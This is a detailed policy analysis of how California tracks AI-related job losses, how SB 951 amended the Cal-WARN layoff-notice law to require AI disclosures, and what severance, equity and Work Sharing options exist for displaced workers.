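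Payroll records are another source of headcounts. TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge* compares the tracker with the Canaries Dashboard, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the payroll company ADP's research arm produce from the records of ADP's clients. The dashboard follows the same companies over five years, so it would capture the customer service company's shrinking staff if that company used ADP throughout. It would exclude companies that opened or closed during those years. Payroll data can't establish the cause either, but pairing them with California's claims would help distinguish a fall in hiring from a rise in layoffs.

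Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers attribute to AI. Giella reports that the firm counted 142,393 such cuts nationwide from January through November 2026. That was 21% of all the cuts it recorded and about 2.6 times the 54,694 it counted in the same period of 2025. After citing AI less often for three months, employers again commonly cited it in November, this time including insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

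Challenger's count addresses the cause of layoffs more directly than the tracker does, but it relies on what employers say. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. The reasons employers give also seem to depend on the setting. In New York, no layoff notice cited AI in the year after the state began asking about it. The count also covers announced cuts, some of which may happen much later or not at all, and it omits jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

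In August the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published categories that group occupations by their relative exposure to AI, along with its 10-year employment projections. The California Employment Development Department welcomed the categories and said it was working to combine the state's employment data with such measures. The tracker's description still lists only the two original scores, both of which researchers at AI companies helped to create. Adding the federal categories would give the state a measure from a government source, but the tracker would still miss people who never file a claim.

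EDD's twice-yearly summary of business feedback could help fill the hiring gap, because it must cover technology's role in hiring and other workforce decisions. For example, a company that had stopped replacing customer service workers could report that. The summary's usefulness depends heavily on how EDD collects the feedback, and the order doesn't specify which businesses to ask, how many, or what questions to use. Comments from a few willing employers would be much less useful than a regular survey asking a representative sample of employers how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI.

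The academic review due in August was to cover early warning signals, so it would have been a good place to weigh this evidence together. Without a public copy, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies recommended tracking hiring as well as claims.

Specialists have asked for better information all year. In June, Michael Bernick, a former EDD director and now an employment lawyer at Duane Morris, told Axios (2026) that "we just don't know" AI's effects on jobs yet, and he supported the state's decision to study them first. In August, Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) argued that the federal government, researchers and the public lacked detailed, impartial and up-to-date data on how AI was affecting workers and companies.

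California legislators considered collecting some of the missing hiring data directly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026), the bill as amended on 14 May would have required employers to notify EDD when they stopped hiring entirely because of AI or other automation. The customer service company might have had to send such a notice, although it could have avoided this by citing any other reason for leaving jobs vacant. Giella's summary of the law Newsom signed in September doesn't mention that notice. She reports that the law, which takes effect in July 2027, requires EDD to study AI's effect on hiring and publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology.

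## Changing the law on layoff notices

Cal-WARN, the state's layoff-notice law, requires larger employers to warn workers and public officials 60 days before a mass layoff. Newsom's order asked the Labor Agency to recommend updates to the law, but no recommendations had become public by 6 December 2026. Meanwhile, the Legislature changed the law itself through SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation was a substantial cause of a mass layoff. But employers judge the cause themselves, and in New York, which began asking about AI on layoff notices in 2025, no employer had cited it a year later. SB 951 didn't change how large a layoff must be to require notice or how much notice workers get, so the agency could still propose changes to both.

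### Who has to give notice

Cal-WARN applies to industrial and commercial sites that employ at least 75 people, or did at some point in the past 12 months. Part-time staff count toward the 75. An employer must give notice before any of these events at such a site:

- a layoff of 50 or more employees within 30 days
- a closure, meaning that all or most operations at the site stop
- a move of all or most operations to a place at least 100 miles away

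Employers must give notice of a closure or move no matter how many people it affects. They must also give notice when moving a call center abroad, according to a 2026 analysis of SB 951 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The act exempts seasonal workers and people hired for a single project in industries such as construction and film. Employers also don't have to give notice if a physical calamity or an act of war forces the layoff.

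The federal WARN Act also requires 60 days' notice, but it covers fewer layoffs. It applies to employers with at least 100 full-time employees, and a layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it affects at least a third of the full-time workforce at the site. A factory that lays off 60 of its 300 workers therefore must give notice under California law but not under federal law. The California Workplace Law Blog (2025) describes the state's requirements as "broader and more stringent".

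The employer must send the notice to the affected employees, EDD, the local workforce board, and the chief elected official of the city and county. Until the end of 2025, the notice only had to contain what federal law requires, according to the employment lawyers Heller and Wilger. That includes the expected date of the layoffs and whether they are permanent.

Since 1 January 2026, SB 617 has required layoff notices to include more information, which EDD's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026) lists. An employer must state whether it will arrange help for its workers, such as an orientation on job-search services, and whether it will do so through the local workforce board or someone else. If it chooses to arrange help, it must do so within 30 days of the date of the notice. The notice must also describe the board's services and CalFresh,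 the state's food assistance program, and give working contact details for the board and the employer. These additions help workers find support, but they don't require the employer to explain why it is cutting jobs.

An employer that gives too little notice owes each affected worker back pay for the period of the violation, plus any medical costs that the company's benefit plan would have covered. This liability is limited to 60 days or half the number of days the person worked there, whichever is shorter. The employer also faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day unless it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. Workers, unions and local governments can sue, and the court can make a losing employer pay their legal fees.

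### One employer, two layoffs

Suppose a company has 120 full-time employees at one site in California and plans to lay off 60 of them on 1 December 2026. All 60 have worked there for more than a year. The site has more than 75 employees and the layoff affects more than 50, so the company must give notice by 2 October. If it sends the notice on 2 October and chooses to arrange services for its workers, it must arrange them by 1 November. The layoff affects half the workforce, so the federal act applies too.

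If the company gives only 30 days' notice, the civil penalty could reach $15,000 (30 × $500). The company would also owe its 60 workers about $252,000 in back pay, at $200 a day each and counting only the roughly 21 working days in a 30-day period.

If the company lays off 49 people instead, it does not have to give notice under Cal-WARN. It could then lay off another 11 on 31 December, just outside the 30-day period, and still not have to give notice, although it would have cut the same 60 jobs. Federal law closes some of this gap by generally counting smaller rounds of layoffs within 90 days together, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes (29 U.S.C. section 2102(d)).

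Recent hires can also keep a layoff below the threshold. Cal-WARN defines an employee as someone who has worked for the employer for at least six of the past 12 months. If 11 of the 60 people had started in the past five months, only 49 would count.

### How SB 951 changed on its way to Newsom

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951 on 2 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026), more than three months before Newsom signed the order. The first version went much further than the final law. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it would have required 90 days' notice of layoffs due to AI or automation that affected at least 25 workers or 25% of the workforce. The company in the example would have owed notice even if it laid off only 49 people, if AI was the cause.

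The Senate passed a milder version of SB 951 by 28 votes to 9. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the vote took place on 20 May, the day before Newsom signed N-6-26. The table compares the April version, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins described for employers, with the Senate's version and the signed text.

| Provision | April version | Version the Senate passed | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
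| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days, as before |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 25 workers in 30 days | 50 employees in 30 days, as before |
| Role of AI or automation | Whole or primary cause | Whole cause | Whole cause or a substantial part of it |
| Notice to EDD when an employer stops hiring for a job because of AI | Yes | Yes | No, but EDD must report on hiring by 2028 |
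| Right to bid first on the employer's other jobs | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | No |
| Protection from being fired without good cause during the notice period | Yes | Yes | No |

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. By the privacy committee's hearing on 1 July, its supporters included nurses', teachers' and service workers' unions, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and TechEquity Collaborative. They argued mainly that the state needed information. In a joint letter, labor groups said the state needed reliable local data on AI-related job losses before it could respond, and called the bill "a small, but crucial first step".

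The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, joined by groups representing technology companies, banks, hospitals, restaurants, retailers and farmers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that employers would face extra duties for AI-related layoffs but not for equally large layoffs with other causes. It also objected to the bill counting independent contractors, whom Cal-WARN does not cover.

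Cities, counties and the University of California opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A coalition of local governments argued that giving displaced workers first claim on other jobs would conflict with civil service exams, seniority rules and union contracts.

The committee's staff found that the bill would have created a second notice law beside Cal-WARN, covering different people and requiring notice to different officials. A community college laying off employees and contractors at the same time would have needed two kinds of notice. Reyes agreed to put the layoff provisions into Cal-WARN instead. That removed the overlap but also dropped the bill's coverage of contractors and public employers, the right to bid on other jobs, and the protection against being fired during the notice period.

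One business objection led to a broader bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group argued that employers could almost never establish that AI had caused a layoff "in whole", because companies usually have several reasons for cutting jobs. The committee's staff agreed, and Reyes extended the disclosure rule's definition to layoffs caused "in substantial part" by AI.

After the July hearing, legislators also dropped the requirement to report a stop in hiring. Under the committee's proposed amendments, it would have applied to employers of any size, including state and local governments. Legislators also removed the requirement that layoff notices name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI system. The notices will therefore show, for example, that a customer-service chatbot replaced workers, but not which company made or supplied it.

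### Why the law came before the advice

The Chamber's coalition asked legislators to wait. It argued that N-6-26 had set up a careful, evidence-based review of Cal-WARN, and that SB 951 would impose new rules before the review was finished. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers* had suggested that the timing of the review could benefit employers.

If the Legislature had waited for the Labor Agency's recommendations, it would have had to start again under another governor. It gave SB 951 final passage on 31 August, according to Amendment's *SB951 California* (2026), at the end of its two-year session. Bills that had not passed by then died. Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) notes that this was his last day to sign or veto bills before leaving office. The agency's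 recommendations were due 48 days after he signed.

Newsom could still have vetoed the bill and told legislators to wait for the agency's advice. But Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that unions had tied their support for a presidential campaign to eight AI bills. This was one of the easier ones to accept. By September, legislators had removed almost everything that would have conflicted with a later overhaul of Cal-WARN. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents SB 951 and other new worker protections as building on the May order.

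### What employers will have to disclose

As signed, SB 951 applies when an employer already owes a Cal-WARN notice and automation that replaces workers is all or a substantial part of the cause of the layoff, closure or move. The law also covers automation other than AI, so a warehouse that replaces workers with conventional robots would have to disclose it.

Such an employer must put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also state how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, the occupations and work locations affected, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system involved. EDD must publish a summary of these notices online, along with a statewide summary each quarter. Littler points out that the law does not change which employers Cal-WARN covers, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

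Suppose the 120-person company plans its layoff of 60 people for 5 April 2027 instead. It is replacing 35 customer service agents with a chatbot and cutting 25 sales jobs because it lost a large contract. It must give notice by 4 February, and the AI disclosure would cover the 35 agents: their job titles, where they work, the customer questions the chatbot will answer, and the fact that the system is a chatbot. The 25 sales workers would appear in the notice as usual. If the company replaced 49 agents with the chatbot and cut no other jobs, it would not have to disclose anything.

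The disclosure rules will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, because the signed text sets no other date and California laws normally start on the 1 January after they pass. Giella gave July 2027 as the start, but she may have confused SB 951 with SB 947, which restricts the use of AI in firing and discipline. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

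The first layoffs with an AI disclosure will probably happen around 2 March, 60 days after the earliest notices that must include one go out on 1 January. Employers that send notices in December for layoffs in early 2027 can presumably leave the disclosure out.

### Employers judge the cause themselves

The law does not define "substantial part". In the example, the company could argue that falling revenue forced it to cut customer service and that it adopted the chatbot only to cope with fewer staff. But it might have started testing the chatbot months earlier, when sales were still strong. Falling revenue and the chatbot may both have contributed to the layoffs, and the employer decides which explanation goes in the notice. Earlier versions of the bill would have let EDD and the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state labor law, write regulations that might have settled such questions, but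 the signed law does not.

Some layoffs connected with AI probably fall outside the definition. The privacy committee's analysis reports that Oracle laid off about 30,000 people worldwide in March to help pay for AI infrastructure. If a company cuts jobs to free up money for data centers, AI is a reason for the layoffs but isn't "replacing or automating" those jobs, so the company could truthfully leave out the disclosure.

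A missing disclosure will also be hard to interpret. Employers have to add the AI information only if they decide the definition applies, and they don't have to state that it doesn't. EDD will therefore receive the same kind of notice from a company whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI, one that considered AI a minor factor, and one that preferred not to mention it.

The penalty for wrongly leaving AI out of a notice is unclear. Cal-WARN imposes back pay and civil penalties for failing to give notice, and SB 951 did not amend the sections that set these penalties to mention incomplete notices. An employer that gives a full 60 days' notice but omits the AI information might argue that it owes nothing. The Labor Commissioner can enforce the notice requirements and examine an employer's books and records, but would first need a reason to doubt a particular notice, such as a chief executive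 telling investors that AI had made the jobs unnecessary.

Employers can have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. The privacy committee cited a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". But an official layoff notice goes to the workers losing their jobs, their mayor and a state agency, and the employer has little to gain from telling them that AI is taking over the work.

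### New York and Connecticut

New York's experience suggests that employers will rarely disclose this information. In 2025 the state's labor department began requiring businesses to state on their layoff notices whether AI was involved. A year later, no notice had cited AI, according to Giella. In its letter opposing SB 951, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group said that businesses had filed more than 160 notices since the change.

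AI may not have caused many of those layoffs. But employers nationwide publicly blamed it for more than 140,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, and it seems likely that some of those cuts were in New York. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney and chief executive of Guardian HR, told Giella that the checkbox will mean little until the state makes clear what counts as AI-related and whether employers have to answer.

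California's rule should do somewhat better. Disclosure is clearly mandatory when the definition applies, and the employer has to describe the tasks and the technology, which gives investigators something specific to check. But having to give those details also makes it more burdensome to admit that AI was a cause, whereas a New York employer can answer yes without explaining which jobs a system has taken over.

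Connecticut has a similar law, Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026 and which took effect in October. According to Giella, employers issuing WARN notices must address whether the job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. "Connected to" is a looser test than California's "substantial part" and might cover a company that cut jobs to pay for AI. It is too early to tell whether employers will answer differently from those in New York.

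### What SB 951 left for the Labor Agency

The order called for revisions to Cal-WARN that respond to emerging industry trends and provide "early warning data" on them. SB 951 does a small part of this. It will produce some data on large layoffs that employers attribute to automation, but it won't cover smaller or gradual cuts, or jobs that employers stop filling. The Labor Agency could have addressed any of these gaps in its November recommendations.

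A standard electronic form looks like the easiest improvement. Cal-WARN specifies what a notice must contain but not how to format the data. If every employer entered its layoffs in the same online form, using standard occupation codes, EDD could publish figures by occupation, industry and county within days. It could then compare them with the exposure scores in its AI-Unemployment Tracker. The state would learn of large layoffs about two months ahead, much sooner than from unemployment claims. Modern occupation codes would also separate stock clerks from bookkeepers, whom the tracker treats as one group.

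A form would cost the state money, and employers that operate in several states would have to adapt their templates. EDD estimated that carrying out the April version of SB 951 would cost $1.8 million at first and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. That version also required EDD to handle notices about hiring, so a form for layoffs alone might cost less.

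The same form could include a question for every employer about the reasons for its layoffs. The employer would choose from a list that included falling sales, relocation, restructuring and automation, and would have to answer yes or no about AI, rather than adding a disclosure only when it decides that AI was a substantial cause. An employer that wanted to hide AI's role would then have to give a false answer instead of staying silent. New York's results show that a question alone isn't enough, so the agency would also need to propose a definition of "substantial part" and a clear penalty for false or missing answers. One possible test is whether the employer would have laid off the same people at the same time without the technology. This test would still leave hard cases, because companies can't always know what they would have done.

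Lower size thresholds would cover more layoffs. If Cal-WARN applied to layoffs of 25 people, the example company would have to give notice even if it laid off only 49. Smaller employers would probably object that they can't plan 60 days ahead and lack the staff for the paperwork. Workers at small companies need time to find another job as much as anyone else, but a local job market can absorb a layoff of 25 people more easily than one of 500. The agency could compromise by requiring smaller employers to report their layoffs to EDD without having to give 60 days' notice. That would provide the data at lower cost, but it would not help the workers.

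Another option is to count layoffs over a longer period. This would be especially useful for layoffs caused by AI, because a company may automate one team at a time. Under a 90-day rule like the federal one, the rounds of 49 and 11 would add up to 60 and require notice. The Senate's version of SB 951 defined technological displacement as layoffs "within any 12-month period", according to the California Legislature's floor analysis in May, but the notice requirement depended on 25 layoffs in 30 days.

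Counting layoffs over a whole year is difficult for employers acting in good faith. A company that lays off 30 people in January may not know that it will lay off another 25 in September, when it is too late to warn the first group. The agency could solve this by requiring notice only for the later group, while EDD records all 55 layoffs. An advantage of the 90-day federal rule is that many large employers already have to follow it.

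Longer notice would help workers more than it would improve the data. With 90 days instead of 60, workers would have an extra month to look for work or start training while still paid, and local workforce boards would have more time to prepare. The extra month would cost the company laying off 60 people at $200 a day each about $252,000 in wages, less the value of any work they did. Some employers also don't know three months ahead which jobs they will cut.

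If a longer notice period applied only to AI-related layoffs, as Reyes first proposed, the company could save up to $252,000 by describing its layoffs as a restructuring. That extra cost would discourage employers from naming AI as a cause, so the state would probably learn less from their notices. If the Labor Agency wants both longer notice and honest answers, it would do better to propose the same period for every mass layoff. This would also answer the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's complaint about unequal treatment, though business groups would probably dislike the higher cost even more.

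Hiring freezes are the largest gap and the hardest to close. No worker loses a job when a company stops filling vacancies, so a notice would only inform the state. Early drafts of SB 951 also required notice when AI led an employer to reduce hiring, but by June the bill covered only a permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position. Companies can usually avoid making a permanent decision. One that left 50 vacancies open for two years, while maintaining that it might fill them later, might never have had to report anything. Asking larger employers each year how many people they employ in each occupation, and how many vacancies they have, would avoid the question of intent, but it would also mean regular paperwork for companies that had not cut any jobs.

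SB 951 gives EDD until 1 January 2028 to send the Legislature a report on how AI affects hiring. The report may recommend requiring employers to give public notice when they stop hiring because of AI, including when they should give notice and what it should contain. But EDD can meet the reporting requirement in other ways, such as by summarizing existing research, so legislators may not get a proposal. The Labor Agency could have recommended a hiring notice in November 2026, more than a year before EDD's deadline, or left the subject to EDD, which is one of its departments.

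## Severance, Work Sharing and other support for displaced workers

Californians who lose their jobs can usually collect unemployment insurance, but no general law entitles them to severance pay. No Labor Agency proposals on severance, subsidized jobs or Work Sharing had become public by 6 December 2026. Requiring severance would take a new law, and subsidizing more jobs would take money. EDD could promote Work Sharing right away at little cost, but the program is better suited to a temporary slump than to permanent job losses from automation.

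### What a laid-off worker gets now

Unemployment insurance is supposed to replace half of a worker's wages. Because benefits are capped at $450 a week, about half of workers get a smaller share, according to *Fixing Unemployment Insurance* (2024), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. Anyone who earned more than $900 a week reaches the cap. A software developer who earned $2,000 a week would get 22.5% of that, and no more than $11,700 over the maximum 26 weeks.

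Legislators raised the maximum benefit from $230 to $450 in steps between 2001 and 2005. It has not risen since, and the fund's finances make an increase unlikely. Employers still pay the tax that supports the fund only on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, the lowest base that federal law allows. At the average rate of 3.5%, that comes to about $250 per worker per year, whether the worker earns $30,000 or $300,000. *The Revenue and Distributional Impacts of Unemployment Insurance Reform*, a study of California payroll records, calls the state's program the least solvent of the 50.

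California borrowed from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits during the pandemic and has not repaid the money. The debt was $21.7 billion at the end of 2025, and EDD expects it to reach $22 billion by the end of 2026, according to *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026), an article by the taxpayers' association CalTax. Until the state repays the debt, employers owe a federal surcharge that grows by $21 per worker each year. The surcharge had raised about $2.4 billion by the end of 2025. CalTax writes that employers "have paid" $5.97 billion in higher taxes because of the debt, a total that includes EDD's projections for 2026 and 2027.

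The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends taxing the first $46,800 of wages at about 1.9%. An employer would then pay up to $889 a year per worker, more than three times the current average, and the money would cover only existing benefits and a reserve for the next recession. The office adds that worries about the fund have already blocked higher benefits, and that Newsom cited them when he vetoed a bill to cover striking workers. EDD can't change the tax or the benefit on its own. In May, Republican Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares tried to make the state repay at least $5 billion a year, and the Democratic majority set the proposal aside.

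Some people also have trouble getting the benefits they are owed. CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* (2026) reported in August that claims had risen and some applicants couldn't get help from the EDD.

### How a severance law works

Many American employers offer severance voluntarily, usually in exchange for a promise not to sue. A severance law sets a minimum that an employer must pay when it eliminates a job. Most set the minimum at the worker's weekly or monthly pay times a number that rises with years of service.

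The British formula also depends on age. Workers with at least two years' service get half a week's pay for each full year they worked before turning 22, one week's pay for each full year from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each full year from 41 on. A 36-year-old with seven years' service gets seven weeks' pay, according to the UK government's online tool *Calculate your statutory redundancy pay* (2025). The law counts at most 20 years of service and caps the weekly pay used in the calculation. That cap rose to £751 in April 2026, making the largest possible payment £22,530, according to Which?'s *How to calculate your redundancy pay*.

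Australia sets severance pay on a scale instead of as a multiple. Under its *Fair Work Act 2009*, a laid-off worker gets four weeks' pay after one year of service, six after two and seven after three. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Redundancy pay* shows the scale reaching 16 weeks at nine years, then dropping to 12 from the tenth year, when workers usually qualify for a separate long-service benefit. Severance is calculated from base pay, without bonuses or overtime, and most small businesses are exempt.

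Germany's dismissal law sets a standard severance offer of half a month's pay per year of service for workers who agree not to challenge a layoff in court, though workers there have no general right to severance. Since 2023, New Jersey has required employers with at least 100 employees to provide severance of one week's pay per year of service in layoffs of 50 or more people, plus four weeks' pay if they give less than 90 days' notice.

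Suppose the software developer on $2,000 a week is 45, has worked for the same large company for exactly nine years, and loses the job in a mass layoff with full notice. Four of those years came after the developer turned 41, so the British formula gives (4 × 1.5) + (5 × 1) = 11 weeks.

| Rule | Calculation | Severance |
|---|---|---|
| California | No requirement | $0 |
| United Kingdom | 11 weeks at the £751 limit | £8,261, or about $11,000 at $1.33 to the pound |
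| New Jersey | 9 weeks at $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Australia | 16 weeks at $2,000 | $32,000 |
| Germany, standard offer | 4.5 months at $8,667 | $39,000 |

Britain's limit on the weekly pay used to calculate severance greatly reduces payments to well-paid workers. Someone earning twice as much as the developer would still get £8,261 in Britain, but $64,000 under Australia's scale. Another year of service would cut the developer's Australian payment to $24,000.

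All of these rules apply regardless of why the employer no longer needs the worker. In Australia, the main question is whether the employer still needs anyone to do the job, so a company that replaces its support staff with a chatbot owes the same as one that closes an office to save rent. California would do well to copy this, because limiting severance to AI-related layoffs, like limiting longer notice to them, would encourage employers to name a different cause.

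### The case for required severance, and its effect on hiring

Losing a long-held job costs much more than a few months' wages. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at shrinking companies still earned about 25% less than expected years later. A company deciding whether to automate a department doesn't pay for any of that loss unless it has to provide severance, which covers part of it. Severance also reaches workers quickly, and they keep all of it even if they find work the next week, whereas unemployment benefits would stop.

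The main objection to mandatory severance is that employers who must pay to dismiss people will hire fewer of them. In *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990), the economist Edward Lazear compared 22 countries over almost three decades. He estimated that requiring three months' severance for workers with ten years' service, where a country had required none, would reduce the share of people with jobs by about 1%. In California that would be roughly 180,000 jobs. Australia requires close to three months at ten years, so the estimate is relevant to a rule like Australia's. But countries with severance laws differ from those without them in many other ways, such as taxes and union strength, and his comparison can't fully separate the effects of severance from the effects of those differences.

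Evidence from American states concerns a different kind of protection, the right to sue over dismissal. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that employment rates fell by 0.8% to 1.7% in states whose courts let workers sue when an employer broke an implied promise of job security. Two other doctrines that protected workers from dismissal had no clear effect. A fixed severance formula should worry employers less than the risk of a lawsuit because they can calculate its cost in advance.

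Severance can also slow people's return to work. In Austria, workers with at least three years in a job used to get two months' pay when they were laid off, and those with slightly less got nothing. *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (Card, Chetty and Weber, 2007) compared people on either side of that cutoff. The payment lowered the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12%, and the longer search did little to improve the jobs they eventually took. Some of the delay may still be good for workers, since savings let people turn down a bad offer.

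A modest severance law probably wouldn't stop companies from automating. If AI permanently does the developer's job, the company saves $2,000 a week in wages and recovers even the Australian payment in 16 weeks, not counting the cost of the AI. The same payment would matter more to a company facing a short slump, which might need to hire again within months. Employers could also avoid severance by leaving vacancies unfilled.

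The cost to employers depends heavily on the formula. The company in the Cal-WARN example lays off 60 people who each earn $200 a day. If they had worked there for five years on average, New Jersey's formula would cost the company $300,000. Another 30 days' notice would cost $252,000, and the company would get some work in return. New Jersey also bars employers from using the required payment to buy a promise not to sue, so employers that want one have to pay extra.

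The Labor Agency can't impose severance on private employers. The law firm Fisher Phillips told clients that legislation could follow quickly in 2027 if the agency recommended minimum severance. Legislators would have to avoid conflicting with the federal law on employee benefit plans, which overrides many state rules. In *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a Maine law requiring a one-time payment when a plant closed, because paying it did not require an ongoing benefit plan. A simple lump sum would therefore be safer than monthly payments or a scheme that required case-by-case decisions.

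### Stock and other equity

The order also asked the agency to look at "stock or other forms of equity" as compensation for displaced workers. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares delivered over several years, and workers who are laid off usually lose the shares they have not yet received. Suppose a developer is granted 4,000 shares, delivered in equal quarterly amounts over four years, and loses the job after two and a half years. The developer keeps 2,500 shares and loses 1,500. At $50 a share, the lost shares are worth $75,000, far more than most severance formulas would pay.

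A law could require companies to hand over some of those shares early. If it covered shares due in the six months after a layoff, the developer would get another 500 shares, worth $25,000. The law could also give people more time to use stock options, which let workers buy shares at a fixed price. Many companies cancel options about 90 days after someone leaves, and a person without a salary may not have the cash to buy the shares by then.

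Equity rules would not help most displaced workers, because employees such as call-center staff and bookkeepers rarely own company stock. Workers who own shares in a private company may be unable to sell them when they need the money. Employers could also respond by granting less stock, or by granting it one year at a time so that workers had less to lose in a layoff. The agency could publish examples of good practice without new legislation, but a requirement would need a statute.

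### Work Sharing

California had the first Work Sharing program in the country, according to an old California EDD leaflet. An employer that needs less work done can cut everyone's hours instead of laying off some of its staff, and workers whose hours are cut by 20% receive 20% of their full unemployment benefit.

To qualify for Work Sharing, an employer must cut hours and wages by 10% to 60%, under California EDD's program rules. The cut must affect at least two people and at least 10% of the workforce or of a department. The employer must maintain health and retirement benefits, estimate how many layoffs the plan will avoid and, if there is a union, get its signature. Plans last a year, and employers can renew them. Seasonal, temporary and leased workers, corporate officers and major stockholders can't take part. Participants must have earned enough to qualify for regular unemployment insurance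 and must accept any work their employer offers, according to California EDD's *FAQ Work Sharing Information For Employers*.

California EDD's *Work Sharing Program Toolkit* (2023) gives the example of a company with 25 employees that needs 200 fewer hours of work a week. The company could lay off five people or move everyone to a four-day week. In the example, everyone earns $1,000 a week and qualifies for the maximum weekly unemployment benefit of $450.

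| Each week | Five layoffs | Four-day week for all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's wage bill | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Benefits the state pays | 5 × $450 = $2,250 | 25 × $90 = $2,250 |
| Income of those affected | $450 for each of the five | $890 for each of the 25 |
| Total income of all 25 | $22,250 | $22,250 |

In this example, Work Sharing costs the unemployment fund no more each week than layoffs would, and the workers' combined income is the same. The loss is spread across all 25 workers, most of whom could probably manage on $110 less a week, while five people losing $550 each could easily fall behind on rent. The company keeps its trained staff but pays for health insurance and other benefits for 25 people instead of 20. Over time the fund could gain, but it would lose money if the company would have kept everyone anyway, or if the laid-off workers would have found new jobs within weeks.

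### Why few employers use it

The order calls Work Sharing and similar programs "currently underutilized" but gives no enrollment figures. Ideally, the Labor Agency's workplan would begin with the number of employers and workers enrolled, because nobody can judge a plan to expand a program without knowing the program's current size.

The order focuses on making employers aware of Work Sharing. Lack of awareness is a plausible obstacle, but the program's rules also give employers reasons not to apply. Employers have to list every participant by name and Social Security number, report to EDD, and get the union's agreement if there is one. Managers may also prefer to choose whom to lay off, and may worry that their best workers will leave if their pay drops by a fifth.

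California's unemployment tax may add to the problem. The state raises a company's tax rate as its workers draw more benefits, and the Legislative Analyst's Office found that this discourages eligible workers' use of benefits. The office proposes basing the rate on whether a company's workforce grows or shrinks. A company that shared work would then have a lower rate than one that laid people off, which would make Work Sharing more attractive.

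The $450 cap also means that the program replaces little of the pay that well-paid staff lose. The developer on $2,000 a week would lose $400 in wages in a four-day week and receive $90 in benefits. In the toolkit's example, each worker loses $200, so the same $90 replaces almost half. Many of the technology workers whose layoffs prompted the order would therefore benefit least from Work Sharing.

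EDD could do a good deal without legislation. It already runs webinars and takes applications online, and it could contact employers in industries where orders or hours are falling. It can also use Cal-WARN notices to identify companies planning large layoffs, though most have probably decided by the time they file. Bigger changes would need legislation, because statutes such as *AB1731* set the conditions for a plan, including how employers must treat retirement benefits. Federal law sets the 10% and 60% limits, so California could not widen that range by itself. A higher benefit would also require more money for a fund that is already deep in debt.

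### Germany's program and permanent automation

Germany's version, *Kurzarbeit*, is much larger and more generous. It replaces 60% of a worker's lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. Ignoring taxes, the developer would get about $240 of the lost $400, compared with $90 in California. About 1.5 million workers were on the program at the 2009 peak, and about 6 million were in April 2020.

Studies generally find that work-sharing programs save jobs in a recession, but the effect depends on how the programs are designed. In *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (2016), Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues found that Germany's permanent rules saved jobs at a reasonable cost, because companies knew they could count on them when demand fell. They also found that temporarily making the program more generous during a crisis had no effect. This suggests that California should make Work Sharing familiar and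 easy to use before a wave of layoffs, since emergency measures may come too late to change employers' plans.

*Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession* (Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) compared Swiss companies that were accepted into a similar program in the 2009 recession with companies that applied and were turned down. It found that the program prevented dismissals rather than only postponing them, and that the savings on unemployment benefits may have covered its cost. But the Swiss companies were mostly waiting for customers to return, and a company that now answers its phones with software has no similar reason to keep its phone staff.

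Italy's experience with reduced-hours subsidies is less encouraging when jobs are lost permanently. Giupponi and Landais (2023), in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, found that the subsidies preserved many jobs while they lasted. But less productive companies were more likely to use them, and when a downturn persisted, the subsidies kept workers from moving to companies with better prospects. If AI has made a job permanently unnecessary, a year of shorter hours could delay the worker's move to a new occupation.

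California's Employment Development Department (EDD) describes Work Sharing as a temporary alternative to layoffs for businesses whose production or services have fallen, and says that employers can't use it "as a transition to a layoff". A company that automates a fifth of its customer service may still be serving as many customers as before, so it's unclear whether it would qualify.

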